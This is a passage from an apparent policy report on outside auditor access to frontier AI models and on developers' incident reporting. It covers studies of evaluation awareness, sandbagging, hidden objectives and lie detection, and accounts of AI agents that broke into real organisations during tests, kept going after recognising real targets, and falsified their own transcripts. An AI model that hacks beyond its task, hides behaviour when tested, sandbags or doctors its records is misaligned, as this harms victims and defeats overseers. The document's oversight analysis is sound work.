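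This should work reasonably well for abilities that a light test can reveal, but it works badly for deception, because a model that hides its behaviour would pass the light test and never trigger the deeper one. The trigger for a deeper test of deception should be something the model can't influence, such as the computing power used in training or the company's decision to let it work unsupervised on internal systems.

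The question an auditor must answer matters as much as the trigger. Illinois already bases access on a question, but only on whether the company has complied with the Act. An auditor could receive everything needed to answer that and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

### Bargaining over the scope

If the access a company must give depends on the claim being checked, the company can reduce that access by narrowing its claim. It could replace "no meaningful help with biological weapons" with "refuses 99% of these 500 questions". An evaluator could check the new claim in a few days with black-box access, but the claim could be true of a very dangerous model. Somebody other than the company should therefore decide which claims it has to defend.

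OpenAI's recent agreements show how a developer can deliver less than it voluntarily promised. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting its White House Accord commitments, which are weaker than the pledge. He hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access, and it still may.

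The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed transparency condition would let readers see that a company had agreed only to a narrow test, but the evaluator would still need legal backing or some other bargaining power to get a broader one.

### Enforcing a graded rule

Some parts of a graded rule are easy to enforce. A regulator can count 20 business days or check whether the evaluator received a helpful-only model. It is much harder to decide whether a model has made "a significant jump in capabilities", and a company that releases several models a year could dispute the point each time.

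Legal rights to access can be weak in practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, notes that access is hard to get even under the EU's data protection law because the law is poorly enforced. It adds that IT auditors in other fields have full access to material about operational processes and performance, despite similar concerns about intellectual property.

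A simpler rule could follow the IT model. The law could give auditors a right to all relevant material and let them decide what they need for each claim. The company could ask a regulator to refuse excessive requests. Access would still vary with the question, but the company would have to justify restrictions, rather than the auditor justifying every addition. The company would also have to be ready to open sensitive systems at short notice, which would be expensive even if auditors rarely asked.

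Delay would remain a problem under either rule. If an evaluator has 20 business days and spends 10 of them arguing for permission to fine-tune the model, the company has halved the time for evaluation without formally refusing anything. A rule could prevent this by starting the 20 days only once the evaluator has the required access, and by barring release until those days have passed.

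## Does deeper access change what an audit finds?

Given its drawbacks, extended access is worth requiring only if it helps auditors reach better conclusions. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that deeper access allows more kinds of tests. Researchers have since begun to measure how often those tests change an auditor's conclusions, mostly using small or deliberately altered models whose faults the researchers already know.

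### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor puts n independent requests to a model and it never fails. Call the model's true failure rate p. The chance that it handles any one request properly is 1 − p, so the chance that it handles all n properly is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result, the auditor sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

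(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. They use it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial, as regulators require, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods.

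This is why the earlier deception example has 30,000 tests, as 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000. Fewer tests could easily miss rare failures.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A model that answered a million requests a day and failed on 1 in 10,000 would fail about 100 times daily.

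Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark, that is good evidence that its harm rate is below 1%, though 299 prompts would be enough to show this. The rate could still be almost 0.6%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take a benchmark nearly 58 times as large.

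A better method of attack can replace thousands of prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team (testers who try to make a model misbehave) succeeds against a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An auditor using ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much, assuming that a dangerous model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on 1 in 2,000.

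Kaur chose these rates only to illustrate the mathematics, but they suggest that access to gradients or fine-tuning is valuable if it makes evaluators much more likely to expose a dangerous model without making safe models look dangerous.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. Similarly, an AI auditor with a careless scoring method could miss failures that occurred during the tests.

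### Models that recognise a test

Clean test results are weaker evidence if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of an auditor's 30,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about real use, so if the model passes them all, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. The auditor wouldn't know this, because they can't easily tell which tests the model recognised. If it recognised all of them, even a million clean results would put no limit on how often it fails in real use.

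*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 transcripts to measure how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

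The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, so the problem will probably get worse.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how often models notice tests unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has established. Models' remarks in their reasoning text provide a lower bound. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Neither measure shows how often recognizing a test changes what a model does.

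*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the tests to be reliable.

Access to a model's internals could help. The same study trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and for every model the classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. This check doesn't depend on what the model writes, which could matter a great deal because models can learn to keep their suspicions of being tested out of their written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to do this, which could still infer from clues in the prompt that it was being tested, almost as well as the original model.

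Evaluators with white-box access can also alter a model's internal signals. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the signals associated with being tested and the model's safety-related behaviour changed too. An auditor could run a test normally, then again with the signal weakened, and see whether the model still behaves well. Outsiders can't do this to a closed frontier model unless the company helps them.

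Another option is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in simulated deployments of GPT-5.2, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within 2.6 times the rates in real use. Traditional evaluations were generally much further off.

Outsiders need examples of real use to imitate it. Li and colleagues had to rely on public conversations, which are unlikely to match any company's traffic, so access to a company's logs could improve even a black-box test. Even with logs, though, a test can only be so realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't give to models yet. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

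### Trading access for data and computing power

Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho ran the most systematic comparison so far for *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. In place of a human auditor, they trained a small neural network on examples with known answers and scored it on new ones. They varied how much of the target model this detector could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which represented computing power. They tried every combination 64 times with different random settings to find out when more of one resource could make up for less of another.

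At the lowest level of access, the detector received only the target model's final answer. It then received the scores or probabilities behind that answer, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The researchers started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input.

**Estimating unfairness.** In one task, the detector had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and measured the detector's mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps.

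Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large detectors, and making the detector larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and an auditor mainly needs enough answers to estimate them.

**Catching substituted answers.** When an auditor asks a company's model about one loan applicant, the company could secretly return the model's answer for another. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers. For each substitution, they chose the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They measured detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that the detector scores a substituted response as more suspicious than an honest one.

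With only final answers, the detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" doesn't indicate which applicant it belongs to. Access to the model's underlying score raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Increasing the data beyond about 100 queries per model made little difference.

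Access was therefore essential for this task, but it didn't make the detector reliable. Even with those gains, the average AUROC was about 0.69, so the detector would still rank an honest response as more suspicious than a substituted one about three times in ten. The experiment also assumed the company would hand over the other applicant's activations along with the answer. A company that invented activations to fit the right applicant might be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect it would be difficult to fake many layers convincingly.

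**Detecting lies.** The third task used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took transcripts in which each model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes after being instructed to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detector received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

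| What the detector had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer was slightly more useful than thirty times as many transcripts. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a rule giving auditors one layer of activations might provide most of the benefit of a rule giving them everything.

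However, the benefit of deeper access varied between models. With only the reply text, the detector scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. On Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving detection, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A minimum level of access that worked well for one company's model could therefore be too low for another's.

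The detector did much worse on kinds of lie it hadn't seen in training. Goyal and colleagues tested it on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, changed an answer under similar pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, it did no better than chance, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

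More data usually made this slightly worse, as did more access for some kinds of lie. The likely reason is that the detector had learned features of the training examples, such as traces of the instruction to lie, that had little to do with lying in general. This is a serious problem for auditors because they can't collect examples of a form of deception that nobody has noticed yet.

Goyal and colleagues state several limits to their work. They studied three illustrative tasks, so other audits may need a different mix of resources. Only the lie detection task involved language models, and it used benchmark transcripts rather than a realistic audit. They didn't test access to weights or training data. Better detectors might also achieve more with the same resources. Their method requires a researcher who already has full access and knows the right answers, so auditors can't use it during a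 real audit to decide how much access they need.

Other work on lie detection also suggests modest gains from access to a model's internals. Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim compared black-box deception detection with white-box probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, the white-box probes "weakly" outperformed the black-box ones. This is a small advantage to weigh against the drawbacks of opening a company's model to auditors.

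### Auditing games

People can combine clues and change their approach in ways a fixed detector can't, so researchers also run auditing games, in which one group alters a model and another tries to work out what is wrong with it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could use the model only through an API.

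This result supports deeper access, but four teams are too few to show much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. And because the auditors who got the weights also got the training data, the result doesn't show whether they needed both, which matters because a company might be willing to share only one.

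Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game in which the auditors' access increased partway through. They prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest, though some had quirks that might look suspicious. A team of three or four auditors had to identify the two sandbaggers.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. They suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that only one model should be released, but that model was a sandbagger. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the auditors didn't trust them enough.

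The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. They judged two of the five models correctly. They caught the sandbagger they had wanted to release and cleared one honest model, but became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which they had identified earlier. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues got better results from training. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes also raised an honest model's score, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter in an audit of dangerous abilities, because if a model can help with a biological weapon after a little training, the evaluator has found the danger whether or not the model was hiding it.

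This is good evidence for letting evaluators fine-tune models, with some reservations. Training on other kinds of question didn't reliably work, so evaluators may need correct answers to the dangerous task itself, which could be difficult or risky to prepare. The researchers also trained these models directly to underperform, and a model that learned to do so on its own might respond differently. The study had one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, so the researchers couldn't estimate how often auditors would succeed in general.

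### The AuditBench experiments

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because players can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make 10 guesses at the end of each attempt.

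With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools didn't use the model's internals at all. They had another AI system generate many varied prompts for techniques that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer:

- Making the model continue a piece of raw text raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Making it write the user's next message gave 53.2%.
- Making it begin its answer with chosen words gave 51.6%.

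White-box tools helped only with some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more robustly not to confess, the auditing agent was slightly less successful with the tools than with chat alone. One tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Auditors who try to suppress a model's awareness of a test could run into a similar problem.

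One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. With chat access, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts on one model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, drew attention to AI governance and raised this to 8 of 16. Looking inside a model can therefore reveal something that ordinary questioning misses, but two of the black-box tools did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts.

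Some of the white-box tools' poor performance may be due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to act on good evidence or got distracted by noise, and they expect more capable agents to do better. They note that their main results come from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. They cite earlier work in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than prompting could. To try this, an evaluator would need an earlier checkpoint as well as the finished model.

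The AuditBench results weaken the claim that white-box access reliably improves audits, but they don't support restricting evaluators to the public product. The most successful tools required more control over the model than a chat window provides and enough computing power to run many prompts. A company could grant both without releasing its weights.

### Which questions need internals

An auditor who wants to know how often something fairly common happens benefits most from more queries. For example, the auditor may want to know whether a model treats two groups differently or refuses at least 99% of a certain kind of request. For these questions, black-box access with a limit of 50,000 queries may be much more useful than white-box access with a limit of 500. The tests still have to resemble real use, so the auditor may also need examples from the company's logs.

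Fine-tuning seems more useful than reading activations for finding out the most a model can do. In the sandbagging game, even the unsuccessful auditors did better once they could train the models.

Access to a model's internals matters most when the auditor can't trust its outputs. The company may be substituting answers, or the model may be changing its behaviour because it recognises a test. Goyal and colleagues' result on substitution is the clearest evidence for this, since no number of final answers made any difference. But the result comes from tiny classifiers, and there may be other ways to confirm that the right model is answering.

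Some questions depend more on records than on the model. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven agreed questions to answer and couldn't query the main model involved. Records could help them reconstruct what the agents had done, but wouldn't show whether that model would do it again.

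No form of access yet allows an auditor to certify that a frontier model won't deceive people in unfamiliar ways. Lie detectors that score almost perfectly on familiar examples do much worse on new ones. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the agent succeeded only 22.2% of the time, even though each model had a specific fault to find, whereas a real auditor wouldn't know whether there was one. The experiments also used open models much smaller than the frontier systems the laws cover, so success rates on those systems could be higher or lower.

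Legislators can still require deeper access for deception testing, because it gives auditors more chances to find a problem. But if the law also required auditors to declare a model free of deception, they would have to either refuse or claim more than their methods can support.

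## Can developers' own reports be relied on without inspection?

Extended access is easier to justify if outsiders would learn things that companies don't already report. In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests, and the developers had to decide what to tell the victims, governments and the public. Their choices are better evidence of how far self-reporting can be trusted than routine safety reports are, because the news was bad and the companies often knew things that nobody else did.

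### Bad news that developers published

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so the public might never have found out without the disclosure.

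Parts of the account are unflattering. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in four runs that its target was real and had carried on anyway. It also admitted that neither its own staff nor Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, had checked the logs closely enough. Anthropic acted quickly after beginning its review on 23 July, stopping all its cybersecurity tests that day, identifying the three incidents the next day and sending notices to the victims on 27 July.

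But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The earliest break-in dated from April, so Anthropic had evidence of it in its records for about three months without knowing. Even an honest company can report only what it has found, and Irregular's involvement shows that bringing in an outside partner doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a break-in.

Anthropic also interpreted the incidents in a way that favoured the company. It called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because testers had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. This may well be right, but readers would need the transcripts to judge. Anthropic promised to publish one transcript, lightly redacted, and was discussing a review in which METR would see them all.

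Developers can also search their own records on a scale that outsiders can't easily match. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review some 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day, about as much as an entire audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level. An outside auditor would do better to check how the company searches, and test a sample of the results, than to repeat the search.

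### Bad news that came late

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company says the model saw no personal health records.

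Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November, reports that OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took at most 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the government, for a total delay of 84 days.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned to send partial information sooner. Waiting can prevent false alarms, but during those weeks the agency couldn't investigate or check whether the weakness was still there. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

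In other cases, someone other than the developer reported the incident first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on a German website that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

Other companies' silence is hard to interpret. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. KQED pointed out that other companies might have had similar incidents without disclosing them, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

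A developer's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have had an incident, that 30 of the 50 notice it, and that 15 of those 30 disclose it. Of the 85 developers that stay silent, 35 have had an incident, or about 41%. If the law required developers to report every incident they noticed, and all of them complied, that share would fall to 29%. If 45 of the 50 noticed their incidents and all 45 reported them, it would fall to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a duty to report incidents works much better when developers must also look for them.

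### Six days at OpenAI's offices

The most detailed outside check of a developer in 2026 came after AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI invited in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research organisation Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that they agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance:

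- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them only for testing?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What were the main steps, in order?
- How did the agents reason about what they were doing?
- Did they try to conceal it?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well the company's safeguards, investigation and response had worked. The researchers could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

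The researchers had planned to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. For that visit, OpenAI gave them transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments. They still had only about 285 transcripts, and they wrote in their second draft that the material was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

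The extra material changed the report substantially. On the last visit, for example, the researchers learned that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was one agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have worked from less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the rest, but the researchers had no right to demand it.

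The investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it prevented the investigators from putting the model in a similar situation, changing one detail and seeing whether it behaved differently.

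The volume of records also made them hard to review. Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on AI agents to read them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that took time to catch, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they had lied. The records themselves also needed checking, because agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts.

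OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, so readers can at least tell where the researchers think something important is missing.

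Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about the limits of their independence. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the researchers worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this concern affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after comments from OpenAI. A cautious reader might therefore trust the factual findings more than the tone or the choice of what to leave out.

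Mission Local notes that the agreed period began on 26 June, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told the outlet that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. The kind of inquiry METR had proposed in July would also have covered root causes and the developer's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR thought such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

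The researchers' work is good evidence that a few outsiders with access to internal records can add a great deal to what the public knows, even on terms that the company largely sets. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's own report was complete, because the researchers didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The full definition of a critical safety incident in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has four parts:

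- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three parts require serious harm, and nobody died or was hurt. The fourth doesn't, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. That exclusion arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception. KQED describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law leaves out the kind of test OpenAI was running.

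Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the last condition was the hardest to meet. The hack caused limited financial loss, which is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. They were also unsure about deception, because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The outside investigators later found that agents had put considerable effort into altering their own transcripts. This strengthens the argument that the fourth part applied, though it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The episode also shows that the law is circular, because a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to tell whether it must report it, even though the report is meant to prompt an investigation.

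Californians would have learned little even about a reportable incident. The state's form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. These reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

### Whether a better definition would have been enough

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used a broader definition, according to San Francisco Public Press. It covered incidents giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so the theft of a model's weights could be reportable before anyone used them to cause harm. New York's final law instead adopted California's definition, as did Illinois's.

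Arnold and Llerena would go further than the earlier New York wording. They want companies to report model theft or loss of control even when no harm follows, along with security failures and surprising abilities in areas such as biology. They also want regular reports on models that companies use only internally. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Fortune, 2026; The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

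The table shows how a better-drafted baseline would have worked in the three best-documented cases if the law had covered all of them and required developers to tell both the authorities and the victims within 72 hours of discovery.

| Incident | When the developer noticed | When the victim knew | What the duty would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, from April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July | Very little |
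| Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Notice by about 15 August |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | By 21 July | Before OpenAI knew the cause | Little for the victim, but a required report to the authorities |

The duty would have helped most in the Medicare case, cutting the delay by almost four weeks. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, or the three months before Anthropic noticed its first one.

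A broader reporting duty might also have alerted the authorities before the Hugging Face hack. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation into a problem that its agents had caused on an internal system. It paused some evaluations and approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the attack. If that problem had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July under a 72-hour deadline, but not until 20 July under California's 15-day deadline, more than a week after the attack began.

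An early report helps only if the agency that receives it can understand it and act on it. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have technical expertise, the power to update the reporting rules, and investigative powers to obtain missing details. They also suggest outside auditors could do some of the fact-finding. Such a law would still let companies report on themselves in ordinary times, but it would go beyond a minimal baseline by giving outsiders a right to inspect after a serious incident.

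Arnold and Llerena also warn that some reporting rules discourage companies from looking for problems. If the law requires a company to report the results of its risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, the company can avoid bad news by doing fewer or weaker assessments. A minimum standard would reduce this temptation, but someone would have to check that the company met it.

### One model, three results

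Routine test results can mislead readers even when every number is accurate. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated.

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length. It completes 40 honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first method would put tasks of that length beyond the model's time horizon.

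Each method has a reasonable use. An employer who wants honest work may care most about the strictest score. Someone worried about dangerous abilities may not want to ignore the cheating, because a model that finds a clever way round a test has still shown some skill. METR doesn't consider the June figures robust, so none of the three is simply correct.

A developer that published only the most convenient figure could mislead readers without making a false statement. A baseline law could reduce this by requiring developers to explain their scoring and give the results under each reasonable method. But somebody also has to decide which attempts involved cheating, and outsiders can't check those decisions without the transcripts.

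### Whether companies keep to their own frameworks

The case for a minimal baseline depends heavily on companies following the safety frameworks they publish. California's legislature noted in its 2025 findings for SB 53 that the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had found similar gaps that year in three leading developers' reports on their chemical and biological tests.

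The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly grades nine leading companies. KQED reports that the institute's latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits. The institute has a strong point of view, but readers can check much of this finding by comparing old and new frameworks. Published frameworks help with this scrutiny because a company can't easily weaken a public promise in secret.

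Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The accusation didn't come from a court or regulator, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, but it shows that a published framework gives critics specific commitments to hold a company to.

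State officials may not be able to tell either. At the August hearing, more than seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Brundage and colleagues also argue that public information about tests rarely makes clear the exact test conditions, whether the conclusions apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. This limits what anyone can learn from published documents, but it doesn't show that companies routinely hide bad results. The available evidence therefore can't establish how often developers break their frameworks.

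An auditor could answer some of these questions with fairly modest access. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, internal records should show which safeguards OpenAI had in place at launch and who decided they were sufficient, so the auditor wouldn't need the model's weights. If the framework's wording was ambiguous, a regulator or court might still have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

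## Can access be given without leaking secrets or models?

Developers object that every outsider they let in could steal, leak or lose something valuable, and that the damage could be permanent. Closing an evaluator's account doesn't recover a model that somebody has already copied. Theft is a safety risk as well as a commercial one, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

Access could expose a company's model weights, its training methods, and sensitive data such as users' conversations or dangerous test material. It could also let someone copy the model using its outputs. An evaluator who could cause one of these losses often couldn't cause the others. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, rated how much each kind of access adds to these risks, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including developers and evaluators. They call their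 ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

### Four things a company could lose

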